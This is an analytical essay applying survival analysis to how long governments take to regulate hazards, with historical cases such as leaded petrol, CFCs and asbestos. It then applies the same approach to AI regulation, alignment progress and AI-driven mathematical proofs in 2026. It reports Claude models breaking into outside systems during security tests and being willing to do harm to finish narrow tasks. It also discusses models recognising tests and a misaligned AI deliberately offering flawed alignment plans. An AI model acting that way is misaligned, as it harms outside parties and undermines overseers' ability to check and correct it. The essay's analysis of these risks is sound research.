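The median depends heavily on the choice of dates. If a measure came before the experts agreed, the wait from consensus to measure counts as zero. Lead paint and coal-burning engines are so old that their first use is hard to date, but this doesn't affect the median because their waits are longer than most whichever dates are used.

| Clock starts at | Median wait for a first binding measure | Median wait for an adequate measure |
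|---|---|---|
| First use | 50 years | 72 years |
| First credible warning | 32 years | 64 years |
| Expert consensus | 0 years | 18 years |

So the same eleven histories can make governments look hopelessly slow or quite prompt. In six of them, the first binding measure came no later than the consensus. Los Angeles is the clearest example. Chowkwanyun's *Two Cheers for Air Pollution Control* describes how the county began limiting refineries' sulphur emissions in 1948, four years before the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit explained that sunlight was making smog from hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. The first rule therefore missed much of the problem, but by 1952 an agency with inspectors and legal powers was already in place to act on the discovery.

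Measuring response times from the date of scientific consensus makes governments look faster than they were, because both industry and officials can delay that consensus. Makers of leaded petrol paid for most of the research on its safety for four decades. Japanese doctors identified Minamata disease in 1956, but the government did not accept until 1968 that mercury from a factory was causing it (Andersen and Clubb, *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*).

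Counting from the first warning has the opposite fault. Historians who know the outcome can search back for the earliest person who turned out to be right. In 1898 Deane listed asbestos work as one of four dusty trades that needed attention. An official who read that report at the time had much less reason to single out asbestos than a reader has today.

The length of the delay also depends on the country. The Netherlands banned asbestos 95 years after Deane's warning and the UK after 101. The United States took 126 years, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* For ozone, the wait from warning to first binding measure was 13 years if that measure is the Montreal Protocol, but four if it is the US ban on most CFC aerosols, which *Ozone and CFC's*, a short chronology, dates to 1978.

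### How the wait for unleaded petrol ended

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. The next year Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the risk, Midgley replied that the company had no experimental data but was confident that the average street would be free of lead.

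In the autumn of 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant making the lead additive for petrol died within about a week, some after hallucinating. New York State banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference, where several leading health experts argued that the additive should stay off the market until someone showed it to be safe. The head of the company that made the additive called it an "apparent gift of God". The meeting closed after less than seven hours, and the company suspended sales while a committee investigated.

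Three years after the first warning about leaded petrol, a committee had only seven months to study the danger. It examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to keep studying the question, but the Public Health Service never did. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how the industry paid scientists who were willing to support it. For decades, about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

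The argument over leaded petrol reopened in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that the lead levels doctors considered normal were far above natural ones. The decisive change came from the car industry. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, sold its stake in the additive in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters to its cars to meet the new Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the company now needed petrol without lead.

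Even then the government took 25 years to phase out the additive. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its rule in 1973. The additive's makers sued and won at first, but the EPA won on appeal in 1976. The United States completed the phase-out in 1995.

A substitute alone had not been enough to get lead out of gasoline. Midgley himself had praised alcohol as an anti-knock fuel in 1921, though it was expensive then, and about two dozen countries were using alcohol blends by 1925. But until 1970, the United States had no powerful industry that wanted the lead gone.

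Britain's wait for lead-free petrol ended even more abruptly. In 1981 the government decided to reduce the lead in petrol but not to remove it. In April 1983 an official commission recommended lead-free petrol for new cars, and ministers accepted the recommendation within half an hour of its publication. A well-funded campaign had won over the public, and an election was close. Germany then backed the change in Europe because it wanted catalytic converters to protect its dying forests. Nigel Haigh, who recounts this in Needleman and Gee's chapter, considers it pure chance that the concerns about lead and forests coincided.

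### How the ozone treaty came about

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in most spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. They called for a boycott of the spray cans. Consumers in North America and Scandinavia responded, and several governments then banned or restricted the sprays (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025, *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*). Manufacturers could replace the gas in a spray can cheaply.

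This early success reduced the urgency. Total emissions stayed level from 1975 to 1984 as producers found other customers for the gases, such as electronics firms. After that, emissions rose quickly. Diplomats had been working on a treaty since 1981. The agreement they signed in Vienna in March 1985 committed countries to cooperate but set no limits.

Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited a few CFCs and related gases. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, had persuaded President Reagan to treat the treaty as an insurance policy, since some scientists still had doubts.

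The first version of the Montreal Protocol would only have slowed the damage to the ozone layer. Its members strengthened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when it became strict enough for ozone-destroying chlorine to decline in the long run. The list of controlled substances grew from about a dozen to almost a hundred. The treaty became adequate within five years because it gave its members a regular occasion to revise it. Britain's asbestos rules, by contrast, went almost unchanged for 38 years.

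### Did the rate rise or jump?

The chance of government action did not rise steadily in either case. For leaded petrol, the chance of effective action was high in 1924 and 1925, very low for the next four decades and high again after 1970. Anyone in 1955 who expected action soon because 33 years had passed since the first warning would have been badly wrong. The ozone treaty fits a steady build-up better, since a draft was ready when the ozone hole was discovered, but that sudden discovery still helped to turn a promise of cooperation into binding limits.

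The dates in the main table suggest that the timing of the first binding measures depended more on the era than on how long ago the warnings came. Four of the ten measures came between 1971 and 1974, after waits of 2, 44, 51 and 57 years. Three of those four were in the United States, which in 1970 had created the EPA and passed the Clean Air Act and a workplace safety law, after years of growing public concern about pollution.

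The preface to the European Environment Agency's first volume similarly suggests that a lack of political will delayed action even more than a lack of trusted information. If so, the number of years since a warning is a poor guide to the hazard rate. Better guides would be whether a wave of political concern is under way and whether the law already gives somebody the power to act on it.

In 1990, the political scientists Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry found similar effects when they applied survival analysis to the dates on which US states introduced lotteries. A state was more likely to introduce a lottery if its neighbours already had one, and in election years. Germany's influence on its European partners and the British election of 1983 fit that pattern. But such studies usually track how a policy spreads after its first adoption, so they are less useful for estimating how long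 the first adopter takes.

### Cases that nobody remembers

The main table over-represents failures. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that in most of its cases, nobody took preventive action despite warnings. Writers choose asbestos because it went badly wrong. If an official read a warning, changed a rule within three years and prevented the harm, there may be no disaster for a historian to write about.

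To estimate how much this matters, suppose the table is missing five dangers that governments dealt with adequately after three years. Adding them would cut the median wait for an adequate measure from 64 years to 27, and the median wait for a first binding measure from 32 years to 5. Nobody knows the right number, but five does not seem too high for a century of regulation in several countries.

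The European Environment Agency reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, in which critics said that governments had acted against a danger that wasn't real, and confirmed only four. A government that acted early against a real danger would not appear among the false alarms or among the failures, so the review doesn't show that few quick responses are missing from the evidence.

The table also leaves out some slow responses. A substance may be killing people today without anyone having connected it to the deaths, as low doses of lead did for decades. Such cases would raise the median if response times were measured from first use, but the table measures from the first warning, so it can't include them yet.

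With only eleven cases, chance also affects the medians. Leaving out lead paint alone would lower the median wait for an adequate measure from 64 years to 44. Even if the eleven were a random sample, the true median wait for a first binding measure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to about 50 years. For an adequate measure, the median could plausibly be as low as 27 years, with no clear upper limit. The eleven cases also provide less evidence than eleven independent ones would, because the American cases from the early 1970s largely reflect a single political wave.

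### Where AI stands on the curve

For AI, there are two reasonable dates to start counting from. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument that AI could escape human control to a wide audience. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and many other researchers publicly endorsed the concern. This table shows, for each date, the share of past cases in which governments had still not responded after the same length of time.

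| Clock starts | Years by December 2026 | No first binding measure by then | No adequate measure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 73% | 91% |
| 2023 | 3 | 82% | 91% |

On either date, AI's lack of an adequate measure is not surprising. Ten of the eleven earlier cases (91%) had none after 12 years, and the exception was recombinant DNA. Suppose somebody began with a 50% probability that governments would never respond adequately, and otherwise expected a wait like those in the table. Twelve years without an adequate response should raise that probability only to 52%. With just eleven cases, the true share could plausibly be as low as 59%, in which case the probability would rise to 63%.

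If any of the AI laws passed since 2023 counts as a first binding measure, the wait for one is over and was shorter than most in the table. An adequate measure could still be far off, since the median wait between the two was 22 years in the ten cases that got a first binding measure.

Years in which there was nothing to regulate should not count as part of a government's delay. That excludes most of the years since 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. A historian looking for the earliest correct warning might count from that lecture. Only 27% of the past cases had lasted 75 years without an adequate measure, so counting from 1951 would raise the same person's 50% to 79%.

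The lack of a response so far is therefore weak evidence about whether governments will ever act. It is unsurprising because responses are usually slow, which should not reassure anyone who expects the deadline to come soon. Across the eleven cases, governments took eight adequate measures in 557 years of waiting, a rate of about 1.4% a year. At that rate, the chance of an adequate measure within two years is about 3%, compared with 18% at the rate of 10% a year used in earlier examples. Including the five forgotten successes would raise the 3% to about 4.5%. Someone who assumes 10% a year would need a reason to think that governments will respond to AI much faster than they did to most earlier dangers.

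### Fast technology and slow institutions

One such reason is that AI is moving much faster than asbestos or leaded petrol did. A danger that develops quickly may also become obvious quickly, and governments respond to obvious dangers. Asbestos takes 10 to 40 years to cause disease, whereas smog made people's eyes water the same day. Los Angeles had its first severe smog attacks in 1943, and by 1948 the county was issuing permits and had acted against 57 dumps that burned rubbish in the open, closing 42 of them.

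The table partly supports this argument. For the four warnings from before 1940, the median wait was 44 years for a first binding measure and 64 years for an adequate one. For the seven later warnings, the medians were 13 and 37 years. But the earlier cases are all industrial poisons that took years to do visible harm, so the difference may reflect the kind of danger as much as the speed of the technology or any improvement in government.

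Smog was also politically easier to fight for reasons unrelated to speed. Chowkwanyun explains that the winds spread it over rich and poor districts alike. Hotels feared for the tourist trade, and clothing manufacturers complained that their workers could not sew accurately with tears in their eyes. These businesses pressed the oil refineries to cooperate. The county got much less cooperation from car manufacturers, although cars were the fastest-growing source of smog. The manufacturers planned to release an emissions device for 1958, but within a year of hearing this, officials doubted that they would meet the date. The AI industry's political position will depend largely on whether other powerful businesses come to see AI as a threat or as something they can't do without.

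The opposing argument is that institutions do not speed up when technology does. Legislatures still take months or years to pass a law, and companies can still challenge it in court. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant call the growing gap between technology and the law the "pacing problem". The European Environment Agency wrote in 2013 that the world had become faster at adopting technology and slower at making policy, but it did not measure this, and the later cases in the table give no sign that the first response has become slower.

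David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The response to recombinant DNA came early, when a small group of researchers relied largely on one public funder and had no industry to protect. Leaded petrol got an adequate response only after it had become the standard fuel. A technology that develops faster leaves less time between these stages, so governments may have only a short period when they know enough to act and can still do so cheaply.

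Rapid change can also make evidence easier to dismiss. Gee and Greenberg describe a "latency lacuna" in the history of asbestos. By the time a study showed that asbestos had harmed workers, factories had usually become less dusty. Companies could then say that the results applied only to the old conditions, and checking this took another 20 years or more. AI companies release new models every few months, so a developer can similarly say that a study of last year's model doesn't apply to the current one.

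The two sides of the argument are partly about different parts of the delay. A fast-moving danger can shorten the time before people take it seriously, but it does much less to shorten the time governments then take to act. After the ozone hole became public, governments took more than two years to sign a treaty and another five to make it adequate. Even with General Motors already on its side, the EPA took three years to write its rule for leaded petrol and three more to defend it in court.

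Vinyl chloride is the encouraging exception. The United States set a strict exposure limit within a year of the cancers becoming public news, because the workplace safety law of 1970 had already given an agency the power to do so. If there are only a year or two between an unmistakable warning shot from AI and the deadline, a response as slow as the ozone treaty would come too late. Governments might respond in time if they moved as fast as the United States did on vinyl chloride, but they would need a law and an agency in place before the warning shot.

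## How long hard technical problems stay unsolved

A technical breakthrough requires someone to solve a problem that nobody has solved before, though it needs no votes or treaty. Mathematics has the best long record of such problems, because mathematicians write down exactly what they hope to prove, sometimes centuries before anyone proves it. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, turned part of that record into a survival curve.

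In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and noted when each was proposed and, if it was no longer open, when it was resolved. In 2020 it updated the list and applied the Kaplan–Meier method, which allows for conjectures that are still open. The result closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard rate of ln 2 ÷ 117, or about 0.6% a year.

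At that rate, 55% of conjectures last a century, so reaching that age was little reason to call a conjecture overdue or hopeless. Its chance of being settled in the next decade was about 6%, the same as when it was proposed. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that nobody could ever settle it should have raised that to only 17% after a century of failure.

Bergal lists several possible biases. People may remember old conjectures mainly because they were solved, which would make the half-life look too short, or because they were especially hard, which would make it look too long. The estimates for the longest waits rest on few cases. The data also leave out most questions in mathematics, because they cover only conjectures that became notable.

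The fit is also suspiciously good. Conjectures differ in difficulty, so the easy ones should be solved first, and the rate at which the rest are solved should then drop, as the failure rate did for the air-conditioning units that Proschan studied. Perhaps the rate did drop, and forgotten conjectures hide the change. Or mathematicians may have improved about as fast as the remaining problems got harder. If so, the 0.6% depended on mathematicians continuing to improve at that pace.

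### Six months in 2026

Between 20 May and 20 November 2026, mathematicians and AI companies used AI to resolve three famous conjectures, each at least 80 years old. The first was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, most mathematicians believed it until an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample.

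In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a transformation built from polynomials can be reversed (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). Others had verified it by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

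| Conjecture | Proposed | Resolved | Years open | Chance of lasting that long at 0.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 | 62% |
| Jacobian | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 | 60% |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 | 37% |

None of these waits was unusual, but getting three solutions in six months was. Suppose there were 100 equally well-known open conjectures in May 2026. At the old rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.3 of them in six months, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 290. This calculation slightly overstates how surprising the solutions were, because the six-month period was chosen after they appeared. But the count also omits much, including the ten further advances that OpenAI announced on 1 August.

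Solving three of 100 conjectures in half a year is a rate of 6% a year, ten times the old rate. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be between twofold and thirtyfold. The AI Impacts curve was a reasonable summary of how mathematicians had worked until then, but it stopped being a good forecast when they began to work differently.

Signs of the change appeared before May. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* dates the turning point to July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In February 2026, AI models solved more than half of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had chosen because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. Anyone following these results had reason to abandon the 0.6% well before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved.

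Only three months earlier, Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It did not find a proof, but it raised a longstanding lower bound on the share of the relevant numbers that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis itself as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

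That described the result fairly but was a poor guide to the next three months. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that AI of this kind could reach a proof, and a 5% chance that a single attempt would succeed if it could. The failure should have lowered their 50% only to 49%. The jump in the lower bound was much stronger evidence, and it should have raised their estimate.

Two of the three conjectures turned out to be false. A mathematician hoping to prove the unit distance conjecture, for example, could never have succeeded. Someone could likewise settle a question in AI safety by showing that the hoped-for method cannot work. People therefore resolve problems more often than they get the answer they wanted, so a forecast of rescues based on how often problems are resolved would be too high.

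### Counting work instead of years

In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, solved a problem that had been open for 42 years. Yurii Nesterov invented a fast method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function in 1983, but nobody had proved that it always settles there. Ryu had tried a few times before. Working with ChatGPT, he proved a simpler version in about 12 hours spread over three days, and the full result a few days later. He told Quanta Magazine that he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution, so probably few people were working on it in any given year.

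For a problem like this, the amount of work is a better measure than the number of years. If each unit of work has a small chance k of success, and people have put in W units altogether, the probability that the problem is still unsolved is

e^(−kW).

Suppose k is 2% per researcher-year. Two researchers working for ten years would have a 67% chance of failing to solve the problem, and 100 researchers working for one year would have a 14% chance. The second failure would be far stronger evidence that the problem is harder than people thought, even though it took a tenth of the time.

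Estimating k requires counting failures as well as successes. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that its AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, a success rate of about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Few people report their failures so fully. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that AI's achievements are "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A second pass at the other 344 problems might have a lower success rate, because the agent has already solved the ones that suited it best.

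Work also differs in quality, and the usual way to allow for this is a proportional hazards model, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972. It starts with a baseline rate h₀(t) and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that one can observe:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

Each x describes a condition, and each β sets how much that condition affects the rate. For example, let x₁ be 1 if AI can do original research in the field and 0 if it can't. If having such AI raises the rate tenfold, β₁ is about 2.3, because e^2.3 is about 10.

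Combined, the two formulas weight the evidence from a period without a solution by how much work people did in it, multiplied by how effective their methods were compared with today's. If famous conjectures are now solved at ten times the old rate, the 167 years in which the Riemann hypothesis went unsolved count as only about 17 years at the new rate.

In the model, a condition multiplies the rate by the same factor for every problem, which is clearly wrong for AI. Quanta Magazine explains that Erdős's problems were mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which suit language models better than other areas do. DeepMind's team also tried only problems already written in formal logic. A tenfold gain in those fields therefore doesn't imply the same gain in making AI safe.

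### OpenAI's four-year target

Hoped-for technical rescues in AI rarely have deadlines, but OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years, meaning getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. The company said that it had no solution yet and that its existing methods would stop working once people could no longer judge what an AI was doing. It promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured at that point.

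The plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person and run it at enormous scale. Other AI systems would help people judge its work. Researchers would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models and check that their methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. The company would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced the wider machine learning and safety community.

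The effort lasted ten months in that form. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as The Blaze reported. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power. One of them said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

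The four years end in July 2027. With seven months left, nobody has produced evidence that comes close to meeting OpenAI's own test. How far this should lower hopes of a technical solution depends on how much work people did. Suppose somebody thought in 2023 that the plan had a 50% chance of being sound in principle, and that a sound plan had a 60% chance of working if the company carried it out in full. A complete attempt that failed would lower the 50% to 29%. If the company did only a tenth of the planned work, failure would lower it to 48%.

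The failure is weak evidence about whether the plan could have worked, and stronger evidence about how much effort to expect from a company that is also racing to sell products. Anyone who based their hopes on 20% of OpenAI's computing power should have cut their estimate of future safety work in May 2024, without waiting for 2027. Other teams have continued to work on alignment since then.

### Where alignment stood in late 2026

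The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes long assessments of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, argues that severe, widespread, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. It also lists ways this could be wrong, such as the models having hidden abilities or recognising tests more often than the company believes. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

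METR reviewed that part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own internal report, so it was not a full independent investigation.

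A technical rescue would make powerful AI safe, but present models received the low rating because they are not powerful enough to be very dangerous. That protection weakens as models become more capable, and it may already be weakening in one respect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the July models also posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

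Real incidents suggest that problems persist even after they are identified. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in documents accompanying earlier models. Identifying them early was progress, but the company had not yet learned how to fix them.

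In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the underlying disagreement is about what safety requires. If it mainly requires care and competent operations, Anthropic has faults but could plausibly fix them. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. In the first formula, the question is whether k is small or zero for current approaches to alignment.

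### Will AI speed up the rescue or the danger?

OpenAI's plan relied on AI doing the safety research, and the mathematics of 2026 makes this more believable than it was in 2023. Leike explained at the time that people only had to align the next generation of AI, a much easier problem than aligning a superintelligence themselves, and that generation could then help align the one after it.

The same AI systems also speed up the research that makes AI more dangerous. If they raise the rates of catastrophe and of a technical solution by the same factor but don't speed up political rescues, catastrophe becomes more likely to come first. The chance would stay the same if those were the only two rates. In the earlier example, the yearly rates were 5% for catastrophe, 5% for regulation, 3% for a technical solution and 2% for a treaty, which gave a one in three chance that catastrophe comes first.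 If AI triples the rates of catastrophe and of a technical solution but leaves the political rates unchanged, that chance rises to 48%. To keep it at one in three, AI would have to speed up the technical solution almost eightfold.

Companies also decide what their AI works on. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition leads every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would harm them too much. He expects that self-improving AI could make fast progress uncontrollable. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin objected to Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and to Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this ordinary business.

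The balance can change, however. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. If AI can do useful safety research, a company can improve the balance in two ways, by slowing its main programme and by giving the spare computing power to that research.

### A proof can be checked

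The harder objection is that people could tell when AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis but may not be able to tell when it has solved alignment. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given an exact statement of the hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The standard for success was therefore already set when Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code.

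The checking took about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four tests. Experts had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several separate programs checked the proof itself, including two that have been proven unable to accept a false proof. These programs worked on a copy, where malicious code in the original could not affect them, so the result did not depend on trusting the author.

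People had a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis before they had an explanation of it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks that found no errors. Rubinstein also began a version for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove. This is a good precedent for using work that nobody fully understands, provided somebody can check it.

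Alignment has no such check. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. An AI asked to solve alignment might produce a persuasive but wrong plan, and a misaligned AI might do so on purpose.

Secrecy makes outside checks harder still. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), when METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold it, but outsiders then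 have to rely on METR's judgement.

Some parts of the problem have answers that people can check. In the last step of OpenAI's plan, researchers would deliberately make some models misaligned and see whether their methods found them. AI could run a great many such tests, but success would show only that the methods catch the kinds of faults people thought to plant. In its report, Anthropic infers from experience with deliberately adversarial training only that undetected severe misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

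How much a period without a solution should lower our confidence that a problem is solvable depends on how much effective work was done in that period. Suppose 50 people worked on alignment for twenty years with methods a tenth as effective as today's, and 500 people then worked for four years with today's methods. The first period amounts to 100 researcher-years at today's effectiveness, and the second to 2,000. If the problem, when solvable, takes about 5,000 such researcher-years on average, the first twenty years without a solution lower a 50% chance that it is solvable to only 49.5%, and the next four lower it to 40%.

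Suppose that AI does the equivalent of 5,000 researcher-years of work in 2027. If the problem were still unsolved at the end of that year, the 40% chance would fall to 19%, a larger drop than over the previous 24 years combined. An optimist who expects AI to transform safety research should be ready to lose hope quickly if it produces nothing. But AI's output counts as that much work only if people can tell good results from bad ones. If checking remains the bottleneck, the year's work might amount to only 500 researcher-years, and the chance would fall only to about 37%.

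## What counts as a rescue having arrived

People waiting for a political rescue from AI don't agree on what would count as one, whereas mathematicians agree on what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to show, even though nobody has found one. California has a law on frontier AI (the most capable models), the European Union has postponed part of its own law, and the US Congress has passed nothing comparable. Whether this counts as a period without a rescue depends on what a person was waiting for.

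The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has one of the strictest definitions of a rescue. MIRI wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide and believes that "nothing less" will save humanity. By that standard, no rescue has arrived so far. Someone who only wanted companies to publish safety plans could say that one arrived in California in January 2026.

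Either definition can be reasonable, but a person has to use the same one to make a forecast and to score it. Suppose someone's catastrophe estimate is 40% and would drop to 10% if a rescue came. In January they give a rescue a 30% chance of coming that year, counting any binding law as a rescue. In December they notice that there is still no worldwide halt, conclude that no rescue came and raise their estimate to 53%. But in January they would have given a halt only a 5% chance, so its absence should have raised their estimate to less than 42%.

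A usable definition specifies the measure, the people it binds, the date by which it must come and how long it must last. For example, a rescue has arrived if, by the end of 2027, a US regulator has the legal power and the staff to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and keeps both for at least two years. Listing in advance which events would be alarming also helps, because an incident is then harder to dismiss or exaggerate afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a proposed framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI, so that policymakers hear of them before the point of no return.

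### Four outcomes

A year can end without a full rescue in four ways: no chance for a rescue arose, governments missed a chance, a partial rescue arrived (such as a law that covers some of the danger), or a rescue arrived and somebody reversed it.

The four cases support different conclusions, though people tend to count them all as "still no rescue". When nothing happens, we learn that chances are rarer than we thought. A missed chance shows how governments behave when they get one. A partial rescue lowers the danger a little and may change the odds of further measures. A reversal proves that such a rescue is possible but raises doubt about how long the next one would last.

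That second doubt can matter a lot. Suppose the rate of catastrophe is 5% a year while no rescue is in force. If no rescue ever comes, the chance of catastrophe within twenty years is 63%. If rescues come at a rate of 10% a year and are permanent, the chance falls to 32%. If they come at the same rate but last only five years on average, it is 50%, so reversals remove more than half of the benefit.

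### Why a missed chance counts for more than silence

When governments do nothing, either they are unwilling to act or they have had no occasion to. If they had a chance to act and didn't take it, that rules out the second explanation.

To put numbers on this, let warning shots (alarming events short of the final catastrophe) come at a rate λ, and let each bring an adequate response with probability p. If warning shots are the only route to a rescue, rescues come at the rate λp. A person who has no idea how governments would respond might start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The probability of k misses in a row, averaged over those values, is 1/(k + 1). The probability of k misses followed by a success is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next warning shot succeeds:

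1 / (k + 2).

This is Laplace's rule again, counting chances instead of years. The person's estimate of p starts at 1/2, then falls to 1/3 after one miss and 1/6 after four. If no warning shot has come, that estimate stays at 1/2 however long they wait, and only their estimate of λ falls.

The contrast is sharper for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will never respond, and who otherwise holds the uniform prior. Four missed chances raise that 50% to 83%, but four years without a warning shot leave it unchanged.

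However, missed chances also show that chances come often, which is good news for anyone who had expected few. This table compares two people who both expect a warning shot every five years on average and hold the uniform prior on p, so each starts with a rescue rate of 10% a year. One is fairly sure how often warning shots come (a gamma prior with a = 10 and b = 50), and the other is not (a = 1 and b = 5).

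| What happens in five years | Expected rescue rate, if sure about λ | Expected rescue rate, if unsure about λ |
|---|---|---|
| No warning shots | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| One missed chance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Four missed chances | 4.2% | 8.3% |

The person who was sure about λ loses more hope from misses than from silence. The other person loses more from silence, because it suggests that governments will seldom get a chance to respond. After four misses, this person has learned that governments respond badly but will be tested about every two years.

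The 1/(k + 2) rule also has a generous starting point. Someone who began with a 10% chance of success per warning shot, and was about as unsure of that estimate, would lower it only to 7% after four misses. And the rule treats all opportunities as alike, but a government that ignored four small incidents might still respond to a large one.

### What a warning shot needs

A 2026 LessWrong analysis by writers who want a halt to frontier AI development sets out eight criteria for the hoped-for event. It has to be likely enough, and come early enough for a response. It has to be visceral, and sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI and react by opposing further AI development rather than demanding more of it. A workable policy also has to be available, with people in a position to push for it.

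In the formula, λ covers likelihood and p covers the other seven criteria. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the seven, p would be 21%. At 90% each, it would be 48%. The criteria are surely not independent, since an event that horrifies people is also more likely to turn them against AI, so the true figure would be higher. Still, several conditions that are each fairly easy to meet can together produce a low p.

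The analysis applies seven of the criteria to several kinds of event and leaves out the availability of a policy, which depends little on the event. A pandemic created with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but hard to attribute. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a virus might carry no trace of the AI that helped to design it. A backlash against AI might also fail because people would want AI to help find a cure. A severe pandemic could leave governments too busy to regulate AI while its development continued.

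Military uses of AI are less likely to provide the hoped-for shock. Command systems are secret and have improved gradually for years, so there is no single moment of shock. Footage of armed robots confronting people would be visceral, but Ukraine's all-robot assaults have been treated as defence-industry news. People may also blame the army or the police rather than the companies that develop AI. If using robots saves soldiers' lives, the public may want more robots.

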